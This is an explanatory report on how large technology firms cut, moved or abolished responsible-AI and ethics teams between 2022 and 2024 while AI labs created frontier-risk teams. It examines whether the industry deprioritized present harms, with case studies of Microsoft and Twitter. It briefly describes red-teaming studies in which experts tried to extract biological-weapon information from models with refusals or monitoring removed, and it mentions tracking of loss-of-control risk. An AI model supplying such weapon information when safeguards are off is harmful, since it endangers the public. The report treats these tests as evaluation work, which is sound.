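# Staffing of responsible-AI teams and frontier-risk teams at large technology firms, 2022 to 2024

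## The two kinds of team and the claim about them

Large technology companies employ specialists to work out how their products might hurt people. A responsible-AI team checks AI products for unfairness, privacy breaches, misuse and social harm, usually against the company's published principles. A frontier-risk team studies whether the most capable models could contribute to mass casualties or damage on that scale, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A trust and safety team, usually much larger, writes and enforces a platform's rules on abuse, fraud, hate speech, child safety and disinformation.

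From September 2022 to early 2024, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Twitter and Amazon's Twitch cut, broke up or moved teams that dealt with present harms. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set up teams for catastrophic risk. Some critics attribute both developments to a single decision by the industry to give the harms AI already causes lower priority than the harms it might cause later. This deprioritization claim combines several assertions, and evidence for one may not support the others.

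### The older teams

Most responsible-AI teams go back to about 2018. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and began its search at that year, because most technology companies first took up the subject actively then. They did so under outside pressure. After the 2016 US presidential election, platforms faced hard questions about misinformation and extremism and hired people to deal with them, according to *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023), a CNN report. *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies, including Warby Parker* (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022) traced the first "responsible innovation" teams to the later scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that allegedly misused the data of millions of Facebook users to influence that election. Facebook was fined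 $5 billion over the affair.

Facebook, now Meta, set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Google created a team of the same name that year. Jen Gennai, who had helped write Google's AI Principles in 2017, founded it to apply them to products (Google, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*). The Google team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard (OODA Loop, *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*).

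These origins left the teams vulnerable to cuts. Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, told Vanham and colleagues that responsible innovation at companies like Meta had been reactive. If a firm hires ethicists to answer its critics, it has less reason to keep the ethicists when the criticism continues anyway. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy director, suggested to Duffy that chief executives had begun to wonder whether the investment was worth it.

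Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, for example, warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could harm artists and Microsoft's brand. The tool, which the company was preparing in 2022, uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn a written description into a picture. Testing showed that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. Platformer published parts of the memo in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

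The team could do no more than write a memo, which seems to have been normal. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers in the industry, and found that the ethics workers generally lacked the authority to order changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and the money, so ethics staff relied on persuasion. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered instead to help make a better product. The Microsoft memo's references to brand damage read like the same tactic.

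### The newer teams

Frontier-risk teams took shape in 2023. In July OpenAI created Superalignment, a group working on how to control AI far more capable than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June. Later that month Anthropic announced in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that it was building up a red team for national-security dangers. (A red team deliberately attacks a system to find its dangerous or faulty behaviour before others do.) Over the previous six months Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information from its model through an interface without the public version's monitoring.

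In October 2023 OpenAI added a team called Preparedness. *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists its four subjects: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and adapt on their own. DeepMind's AI Safety and Alignment organization followed in February 2024, and WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presented it as a rival to Superalignment. Governments helped prompt this wave, as scandal had helped prompt the earlier one. Anthropic and OpenAI both linked their announcements to safety commitments they had made to the White House in July 2023, and OpenAI timed its announcement for the British government's AI Safety Summit.

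Biological weapons took up much of the early testing. Anthropic later remarked that every safety framework from a frontier laboratory refers to biological risk, even though large language models are not specialized tools for biology. The best-documented test of the period is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, worked through five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. A random half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which had involved the model.

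GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and by 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 100 participants the trial could detect only very large effects. The result is therefore compatible with a small danger or none, and the model is now long out of date. By 2025, Anthropic had reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that a newer model gave novices some help, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected successors of its o3 model to reach the company's "high" level of biological risk.

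The two jobs differ in purpose as well as subject matter. Microsoft's ethicists examined a particular product shortly before launch and wanted it changed, while OpenAI's researchers measured a capability, in large part to have a method ready for the next model.

### Teams that do both

The work of the two kinds of team overlaps more than their labels suggest. *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (Best of AI, 2024) reports that DeepMind's new organization covers child safety, bad medical advice and the amplification of bias, as well as the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push* (Robson, 2024) reports that Google also moved its Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind in April 2024. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed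 by AI* lists Societal Impacts and Trust & Safety teams beside those for alignment and security. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023), as head of Preparedness, told a US Senate forum that OpenAI was working on bias, misuse and "hallucination" (false statements that a model presents as fact) as well as catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness team also considered dangers that are present harms by most definitions. It ran a public contest for overlooked dangers, and the ten winning entries included one on finding targets for blackmail and scams and another on obstructing people's access to medical care.

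In the most recent example, DIGITIMES reported in August 2026 that Google was about to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind (*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*, 2026). The team's members assess Google's Gemini models for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, although its name suggests the older kind of team. Any count that sorts staff by team name will therefore misclassify some of them.

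### Layoffs, transfers and abolitions

Headlines have used "cut" and "axed" for layoffs, transfers and the abolition of whole units, which have quite different consequences. A laid-off employee leaves the firm, while a transferred employee stays but reports to someone else and often does different work. When a unit is abolished, its members may all leave the company, all join other teams, or split between the two.

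The firms combined layoffs and transfers in different ways. Twitter fired its ethical-AI team, and Twitch laid off its own (Bove, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, 2023). Google reportedly moved about 90% of its Responsible Innovation team to trust and safety (Digital Watch, *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*), apparently without laying off any of the team's 30 or so members (CyberEd, *Google restructures its principal AI ethics group*). Meta reportedly laid off part of its Responsible AI team during 2023 (TechTarget, *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*) and later dispersed the rest, mostly to generative-AI products (Verdict, *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI*, 2023). Unlike Meta, Microsoft transferred staff first, then made layoffs and abolished the team five months later.

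Only layoffs reduce the firm's total staff, but a transfer can change the work just as much. Companies often defend transfers as embedding, which means placing specialists in the teams that build products, and this defense has some merit. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when they joined a project early, and complained that product teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it. But they also described constant reorganizations that broke up the relationships they depended on and scattered what they had learned; one intern had three bosses in three months. An embedded specialist may also report to the manager whose launch they ought to delay. Whether a transfer helps or hurts depends on what the person does afterwards, which outsiders can rarely see.

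The timeline below includes the disbanding of two frontier-risk teams at OpenAI. Bloomberg first reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he announced the end of the AGI Readiness team he had led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence.

| Date | Event | Reported or announced by |
|---|---|---|
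| September 2022 | Meta disbands its Responsible Innovation team and reassigns most members | Taylor |
| October 2022 | Microsoft reduces Ethics and Society to about seven people, mainly by transfer | Platformer |
| November 2022 | Twitter fires its ethical-AI team shortly before laying off half its staff | Vanham and colleagues |
| 6 March 2023 | Microsoft abolishes Ethics and Society | Platformer |
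| March 2023 | Twitch lays off its ethical-AI unit | Bove |
| July 2023 | OpenAI creates Superalignment | OpenAI |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic says it is building up a frontier red team | Anthropic |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces Preparedness | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | Meta splits up its Responsible AI team | Verdict |
| January 2024 | Google splits up its Responsible Innovation team | OODA Loop |
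| February 2024 | DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment | WinBuzzer |
| 18 April 2024 | Google announces the move of its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind | Robson |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | Bloomberg |
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage |

### The claim in three parts

Put so that one can test it, the deprioritization claim comes to this:

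1. Shrinkage: the teams that worked on present harms got smaller.
2. Reallocation: people, money or authority moved from those teams to frontier-risk work.
3. Intention: the firms' leaders meant this to happen.

The claim of shrinkage could be true and the rest false if a company cut staff and saved the money. Reallocation could also happen without anyone intending it, through many separate hiring decisions.

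Headcounts are the obvious evidence for shrinkage, provided they cover the whole firm. Microsoft could truthfully tell Duffy that it still had "hundreds of people" on such work after abolishing a well-known team. Outsiders have little data to check such claims against. Google promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics staff, but Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) found that the company offered few details a year later. Contractors make headcounts harder still to interpret. A former Twitch employee told Duffy that the company had expanded its outsourcing before it cut safety staff. On the catastrophic-risk side, Casagrande (2023) told the Senate forum in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been testing developers' models for biological misuse since February 2023. Its staff would not appear in any laboratory's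 headcount.

According to the review by Deng and colleagues, studies from 2023 onwards describe more specialized responsible-AI jobs and more settled procedures than earlier ones do. The occupation therefore seems to have become more professional in the same years in which several of its best-known teams disappeared. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, and their material consists largely of interviews and surveys, which cannot replace payroll records. Still, the review is a reason not to assume that what happened to a few central teams (specialist groups outside the product teams) happened across the whole field.

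A team's authority matters at least as much as its size, since a team can keep every member and still lose influence. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) asked ethics staff where they sat in the company, whether product teams had to consult them, at what stage they became involved and how much of the product they could see. These are good questions to ask about any reorganization, but the most revealing one is probably whether the team can delay a release.

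Reallocation requires a link within one firm, because money that Twitter saved could not pay for a red team at Anthropic. Evidence of such a link could come from budgets, the destinations of transferred staff and the previous jobs of new recruits. OpenAI's 20% pledge is a rare published figure, but it was a plan for dividing computing power that the company had already secured, and it did not specify what, if anything, would get less. Most of the known destinations were outside frontier risk, including generative-AI products at Meta and trust and safety at Google. Recruiting provides weak further evidence against reallocation. Preparedness opened with two advertised jobs, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer, according to DIGIT, while Microsoft's ethics team had consisted of engineers, designers and philosophers. Google's transfer of April 2024 is the most likely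 exception, because it moved responsible-AI staff into the laboratory that was expanding its safety work.

A firm can shift authority between teams without moving staff. Mądry described plans for risk thresholds that would trigger changes in how OpenAI developed and deployed its models, which would have much more force than a memo. If a firm gave its frontier-risk team such powers while taking them from its responsible-AI staff, that would count as reallocation even if headcount stayed the same.

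Intention is the hardest to establish. Timing alone cannot establish it, because a tight budget, a rush to ship generative AI or a sincere belief in embedding could each have produced the same sequence of events. Public assurances are weak evidence either way. In its statement for the British summit of November 2023, Meta (2023) said that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team, and within weeks it had split the team up. Recordings, internal messages and budget papers are stronger evidence, because they show how leaders explained a decision to the people it affected. In one such recording, according to Platformer, a Microsoft vice president tells the Ethics and Society team that the company's leaders want to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. That is plainly an intention, but it concerns products, not catastrophic risk.

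## Microsoft: one ethics team abolished while the wider programme grew

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and on 6 March 2023 the company told them it was eliminating the team. Less than two months later, Microsoft announced that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, and by the end of the year it counted more than 400. Most of those 400 do a different job from the one the Ethics and Society team did, so the programme could grow even as the team was eliminated.

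### What the team did

Microsoft adopted its AI principles in 2018 and opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to turn them into company rules, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). The Ethics and Society team helped designers apply those rules to products. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles without knowing how they applied, and that the team showed them how and wrote rules for areas that had none.

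One of the team's tools was a role-playing game called Judgment Call, which it published as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". Designers used the game to imagine the harms an AI product might cause and to discuss them while the product was still in development. Ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues said they too rarely got to have such early conversations with product teams.

By 2022 the team was focusing on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. In its memo on Bing Image Creator, the team raised other concerns besides proposing to block living artists' names and build a marketplace for their work. OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team called it "ethically suspect" to grant someone full rights to a picture that replicated another person's work, and thought it likely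 that few artists had agreed to the use of their work as training data. The kind of dispute the team had foreseen reached the courts within months, when Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of another image generator, in February 2023 for allegedly misusing more than 12 million images.

Employees complained that Microsoft had adopted neither proposal, and the company replied that it had modified the tool. Both statements could be accurate, since Microsoft did not claim, in the reply that Platformer reported, to have carried out either proposal. Microsoft also said that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff.

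### Two explanations for the team's end

Bing Image Creator reached its first test countries in October 2022, the same month as the reorganization. John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, explained the cut to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He described the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after those, to customers quickly as "very very high". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

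One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always cared about Microsoft's effect on society and that the negative effects had been significant. Montgomery declined because the pressures were still the same. When others asked about the team's future, he said it was not going away but "evolving". More of the effort would go into individual product teams, which would take over abilities and responsibilities from the central hub. The few employees who stayed found it hard to carry out their plans with so small a group. About five months later, Montgomery told them on a video call that the team would be eliminated.

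Press reaction was critical. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, asked whether Microsoft had decided that there could be too much focus on AI ethics. On 1 May Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office of Responsible AI, gave the company's account in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, which offers models such as GPT-4 to business customers, and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. Closing the rest of the team, she wrote, had "affected seven people". She gave effectiveness as the reason, since no single team or discipline could do the whole job. Microsoft had therefore copied its existing approach to privacy, security and accessibility, with a senior leader in each core business group and a network of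 specialists beneath them.

Speed and effectiveness are partly compatible explanations, since a company in a hurry has good reason to put its designers next to the people building the product. But Montgomery was talking privately to the people about to move, while Crampton was writing for the public after seven weeks of bad press, so the recording is better evidence of the motive for the October transfers. It is weaker evidence about the March layoffs, which were part of a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs.

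The commercial stakes support Montgomery's version. Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI by then, and it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Members of the team told Platformer that as releasing products became more urgent, the company's leaders lost interest in the team's specialty of long-term thinking, by which they meant thinking about the social consequences of products, not catastrophe.

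According to Crampton, the staff moved to user research and design, and the new investment went to a commercial service. Any resources that Microsoft reallocated from Ethics and Society therefore went to products rather than to frontier-risk work.

By May 2023 Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president, jointly headed the Responsible AI Council, the executive body that oversees the whole programme. Crampton presented this as a sign of senior leaders' commitment. But Scott was also one of the two executives whom Montgomery named as pressing for speed, and the council would have to approve any decision to slow down.

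### The Office of Responsible AI and the AI Red Team

After the abolition, Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risk. The Office of Responsible AI is the one with the clearest powers. It writes policy, decides who is responsible for what, and leads reviews under a programme called Sensitive Uses. Employees must report an AI system to the programme if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of these things:

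- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities in an important way
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

Reviewers then set requirements for the project, which carry more weight than Ethics and Society's memos did. The programme received 300 cases in 2023, a third of its total since 2019, and Microsoft reported that nearly 70% of that year's cases involved generative AI.

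Microsoft founded its AI Red Team in 2018 and describes it as the first of its kind in the industry. The team began with security, but by 2024 it also covered failures that involve no attacker and responsible-AI problems such as stereotyped output. It tests models and the applications that Microsoft builds on them.

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the red team as a central group that works independently of the product teams. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, the company's family of small language models. In 2025 it carried out more than 100. The number of operations does not show how many people the team employs.

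Microsoft kept its red team outside the product teams, which is hard to reconcile with Crampton's case against a central ethics team. The company concluded that ethicists worked best inside product teams. But the usual argument for independent testers is that a product manager's own staff may hesitate to find faults, and that applies equally to ethicists.

### Who the 400 are

In May 2023 Microsoft said that nearly 350 of its people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. A year later, in its first annual transparency report, the company said that this "responsible AI community" had grown by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, to over 400, and that more than half of its members now worked on responsible AI full time.

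Members hold jobs in research, policy, engineering and sales. They seem to include more than 140 Responsible AI Champions, over 50 of whom joined the scheme in 2023. Senior leaders pick the champions from their own staff. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an account of how its IT organization applies the rules, describes champions as subject experts who review impact assessments and act as contacts for the teams developing AI. If all 140 count towards the total, they make up about a third of it, and appointing a champion raises the total without a new hire. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) confirms that the added members included both new hires and existing employees.

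Judging by the full-time figures, the growth was probably not mostly relabelling. An increase of 16.6% on 350 gives about 408 people, so "more than half" means at least 205 working full time, compared with 129 in May. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, the full-time staff grew by at least 76 while the whole community grew by about 58. The number of part-timers must therefore have fallen slightly, probably because some of them went full time. Crampton had said in May that the company's leaders were committed to doing this. Microsoft reported adding full-time staff to work on central responsible-AI infrastructure, red teaming, and assessing whether products were ready to launch.

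*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critical assessment by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, converts the 400 into about 300 full-time equivalents. It divides them by 7,133, the research firm glass.ai's estimate of Microsoft's AI employees in March 2023. The result is roughly 4%, which the group calls a maximum because the AI workforce had presumably grown since.

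Each step involves a guess. The figure of 300 is about right if half the community works full time and the other half spends half its time on the subject. Counting only the 205 people known to work full time gives 2.9%, and counting all 400 as full time gives 5.7%. The 400 and glass.ai's count of AI employees also describe different dates and perhaps different populations, since a salesperson or policy specialist among the 400 may not be in glass.ai's count. "A few per cent" is a fair reading, but it is hard to judge whether that is low without a comparable figure for another company.

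The group also argued that much of the work Microsoft reported was not safety work. It reasonably compared one example, research on when programmers find code suggestions helpful, to market research. Another example, "accelerating scientific discovery", is weaker because the group credited this to the responsible-AI team, while Microsoft describes it as an aim of a programme that gives outside academics access to its models.

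The group's last objection bears directly on the deprioritization claim. The group searched Microsoft's 40 pages for words such as "catastrophe", "weapon" and "nuclear" and found none. It missed a promise of external red teaming for biosecurity and cybersecurity, but its general impression was sound. The group, which was worried about extreme risks, complained in May 2024 that Microsoft's programme focused too much on ordinary ones, 14 months after the company had abolished its ethics team.

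Microsoft could break up Ethics and Society, a team of specialists, and report almost no loss from its total of 350. The seven people it laid off were 2% of that total, and their former colleagues in the design teams may well have still been counted in it.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft listed headcount growth from 350 to over 400 among the key takeaways of its 2024 report. The key takeaways of its 2025 and 2026 reports contain no headcount. The later evidence of growth is the amount of work, which Microsoft's 2025 report and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) give for slightly different periods.

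| Work | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Uses cases | 300 in 2023 | more than 450, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Reviews of generative-AI products and features | more than 1,300 in 2024 | nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| AI Red Team operations | 67 in 2024 | more than 100 in 2025 |

Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day. To cope, Microsoft has automated part of the sorting. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and a tool directs them to the requirements that apply. The company says this helps non-experts understand a product's initial risks, and that it has added quality checks to catch mistakes. Product teams also had to identify and measure risks before release under Microsoft's 2023 rules for generative AI, but there were far fewer reviews then.

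*Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) presents a rewritten Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook, as the central change that year. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. Some of its requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only in particular situations, so that the company can add rules for a new risk without rewriting everything. More than 3,000 engineers also attended workshops on how AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can go wrong. Crampton's accompanying Microsoft post, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), describes governance more tightly integrated with engineering, which continues the policy Crampton defended in 2023.

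Microsoft's programme now formally covers catastrophic risk. In February 2025 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework for tracking model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The framework came out of commitments that Microsoft and 15 other organizations made in May 2024. An update in early 2026 set out how the company tracks the risk of losing control of a model, although Microsoft says its operational policy did not change. Over the past year it has also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe dangers, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

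Microsoft also introduced new rules on present harms in the same period. Its Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversations with systems that remember their users. Developers must prevent these systems from behaving like people and set limits that keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with them, with stronger protection for young users. Work on present harms and work on frontier risks have therefore both grown within one programme. The frontier framework arrived almost two years after Ethics and Society closed, so it is unlikely to have benefited from the closure.

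### Design ethics and compliance

The larger programme can change products. Before Microsoft launched a voice feature for its Copilot assistant in October 2024, Sensitive Uses reviewers worked with the developers on the risk that the system would mimic a real person. The developers added a mechanism that blocks any speech too different from the voices on offer. In another case, red-teamers found that a Phi-4 model inferred traits such as personality or place of origin from speakers' voices in 27% of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. Microsoft chose these examples itself, so they show what the process can do at its best rather than how it usually works.

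In both cases the reviewers could test for and block a specific harm. The harm to artists was less well defined. The artists who stood to lose were neither users of Bing Image Creator nor the subjects of any decision it made, and their losses would come from thousands of individually harmless requests. This may not meet any of the three conditions for a Sensitive Uses review.

Microsoft also requires an impact assessment for each generative application, which can include harms that nobody has listed before. But the product team does the assessment, with a champion's help, so it covers only the harms that someone on the team thinks of. Ethics and Society, whose members included designers and philosophers, specialised in thinking of such harms and used a game to teach others the skill. A checklist can spread what such people have already worked out to thousands of engineers, which a team of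 30 could not do, but it is less likely to identify new harms.

Microsoft has partly rebuilt this function. Its Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team writes early guidance on new technology before formal policy exists, and in 2024 it drafted advice on audio, image editing and AI agents. This guidance is close to writing rules where there were none, and it is the best evidence for Microsoft's claim that the work continued after the ethics team was abolished. The team includes social scientists and user-experience researchers as well as lawyers and engineers. Unlike the abolished team, it sits with the office that issues requirements, so product teams have more reason to listen to it.

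The record on artists since 2022 is less encouraging. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI tools, and to pay any damages, provided the customers had used its filters and had not tried to infringe. The promise protects the people who use the tools. News publishers, however, gained finer control over how Microsoft's services use material from their websites after talks with the company.

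Bing Image Creator now runs on MAI-Image-2, a model that Microsoft built and launched in spring 2026. Microsoft says the model's developers named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. The list omits the imitation of living artists, the main subject of the 2022 memo about the same product. The list may be incomplete, and the company's lawyers may deal with copyright separately. But artists can lose work to imitations that break no copyright law, a problem the ethics team had raised.

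## Twitter and Twitch: cuts at firms with no frontier-risk team

Microsoft abolished its ethics team while hurrying to sell models from OpenAI, which set up frontier-risk teams later the same year. There is some room to suspect that the cut and the new teams were connected. There is much less at Twitter and Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, because neither had a frontier-risk team that could have taken over the people or the budget.

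### Twitter's ethics team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's parent company) studied whether the company's own algorithms treated people unfairly. Rumman Chowdhury became its director during its best-known investigation, which examined how Twitter cropped photographs.

Since 2018, an algorithm had chosen which part of a picture Twitter users saw in their timelines. It gave every region a "saliency" score, a prediction of where people would look first, based on eye-tracking data, and centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, tweeted that the algorithm favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, but a handful of examples could not establish a systematic bias. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) therefore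 tested the model on a much larger set of photographs.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) describes a test that joined pictures of two people at random and recorded which person the model chose. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. The test found differences from that standard of 8% in favour of women over men, 4% in favour of white people over Black people, and 7% in favour of white women over Black women. The gap between white and Black men was only 2%. The audit did not confirm users' complaints that crops focused on women's bodies. About 3% of crops missed the head, and those landed on things like the number on a sports jersey.

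Part of the problem was that the algorithm cropped each photograph around the single highest-scoring point, so small differences in score between faces produced large differences in who appeared. Yee and colleagues recommended dropping this kind of cropping rather than building a fairer scoring model, because even a perfectly balanced algorithm would leave people no say in how they appeared. Twitter had already begun testing uncropped photographs on phones, and it had introduced them for everyone by the time it published the audit in May 2021. Microsoft's ethicists achieved much less with their memo on Bing Image Creator, although Twitter's team had the advantage of a public scandal.

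That summer the team invited outsiders to look for faults it had missed. Software companies have long paid hackers to report security flaws, and Twitter (2021) presented its contest as the industry's first such bounty for algorithmic bias. It offered five prizes of $500 to $3,500. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the winner showed that the model preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces, while other entrants found that it rarely picked out people in wheelchairs and favoured English text over Arabic script. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, liked most of the scoring system but objected to the extra points for harms that affected more people. It feared this would steer entrants away from small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

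Chowdhury's team could do this work, including publishing embarrassing findings, only while Twitter's leaders allowed it. Parag Agrawal, then the chief technology officer, gave his permission. A colleague of Chowdhury's told Tech Brew that reminding other departments of Agrawal's support helped overcome their objections.

### The team's removal

Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022. Expecting the worst, the ethics team rushed to publish its research before he did. Three weeks before the takeover, it released a study of bias in content moderation through an open-access service, so it did not have to wait for peer review, according to Business Insider's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* (2023), which summarizes reporting by Wired. About a week after the takeover, Twitter fired everyone on the team except one person, who resigned later that month.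 A Washington Post report republished by Prasashan put the team's size at 18.

Twitter was laying off about half its staff at the time, but the 18-person team lost all but one of its members, so the team was probably singled out.

Twitter's reasons for cutting the team are harder to establish because the company did not answer reporters' questions. Chowdhury has mentioned two possible reasons. Chowdhury told Wired, in a remark reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), that people misread ethics teams' scientific work as part of a "woke liberal agenda." The remark describes what the team feared from the new leadership and does not establish what Musk thought. A political objection would have been odd given the team's latest work. Former employees said the team was studying political bias, and Bove reports that the research could have helped platforms avoid unfairly penalizing people for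 their views.

Chowdhury also blamed money, telling the Post that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". Twitter was cutting costs, but eliminating 18 salaries saved little in a company of more than 7,000 people. The change of owner seems to have been decisive, whatever mix of financial and political motives the new owner had.

The team's work was still needed, because Twitter planned to rely more on AI to find harmful content, as its head of trust and safety told Reuters in December 2022. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, told Wired that outsiders could hardly tell whether the team had any impact inside Twitter, though "the promise was there". The change to photo cropping is at least one visible effect.

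### What X told the Australian regulator

Trust and safety was a far larger operation, and Musk cut it in stages. Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*, reported a further round in January 2023. The most detailed figures come from Australia, whose eSafety Commissioner can require platforms to explain how they protect users. In June 2023 the commissioner sent Twitter's owner, by then called X Corp., a legal notice with questions about online hate. In its answers, published in January 2024, the company specified for the first time where it had made cuts. The percentages below come from eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*.

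| Staff | Reduction after the October 2022 takeover | Left of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety, worldwide | 30% | 70 |
| Trust and safety, Asia-Pacific | 45% | 55 |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 80% | 20 |
| Moderators employed directly by the company | 52% | 48 |
| Public policy, worldwide | 78% | 22 |
| Public policy, Australia | 100% | 0 |

The cuts to engineers and directly employed moderators were both far deeper than the overall 30%, so the cuts to the rest of the trust and safety staff must have been smaller. Many of the remaining staff were probably contractors, who aren't included in the figure for moderators.

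Twitter's total workforce had fallen by about two-thirds by February 2023, according to Business Insider, and the Post put the cut at three-quarters by the end of March. Safety engineering and policy therefore lost close to the same share of their staff as the whole company. Trust and safety overall seems to have lost a smaller share, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of worker. The reasons for Twitter's general layoffs are enough to explain most of these losses, but not those on the ethics team.

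Over the same period, the median time to respond to a user's report about a tweet rose by 20%, and for direct messages it rose by 75%. The delay for direct messages matters more because the company relied entirely on users' reports to find hateful ones. X also told the regulator that, as of May 2023, it ran no tests on its recommendation systems to reduce the risk of their spreading hateful posts, the sort of risk the ethics team used to ask about. It is unclear whether Twitter ran such tests before the takeover, so the layoffs may not be the reason.

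X also changed what it was prepared to tolerate, and cost-cutting cannot explain this because reinstating users saves no salaries. Between November 2022 and May 2023 it reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, a figure that eSafety understands to cover Australia alone. X had suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct, and it gave none of them extra scrutiny on their return. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety commissioner, called the combination of more reinstated users and fewer safety staff "a perfect storm".

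X reported all these figures itself. They are better evidence than a press statement because the company was legally required to answer, but some of its answers were wrong, irrelevant or badly incomplete at the deadline, which had been extended twice. X later supplied more information, but eSafety still issued a formal notice that it had failed to comply.

### Twitch

Twitch set up its responsible-AI team in 2022 after years of complaints from women and people of colour. Critics said the algorithms that recommended streamers to viewers made existing bias worse. Nelson (2023), in *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)*, summarizes the Post's account of what followed. At the company's convention, the team's principal product manager told streamers that Twitch wanted to lead in fair recommendations, and asked them to fill in demographic surveys so the team could look for discrimination.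 The following March, Twitch laid off the whole team, a "handful" of people. Others who had worked on the problem as part of their jobs moved to different subjects.

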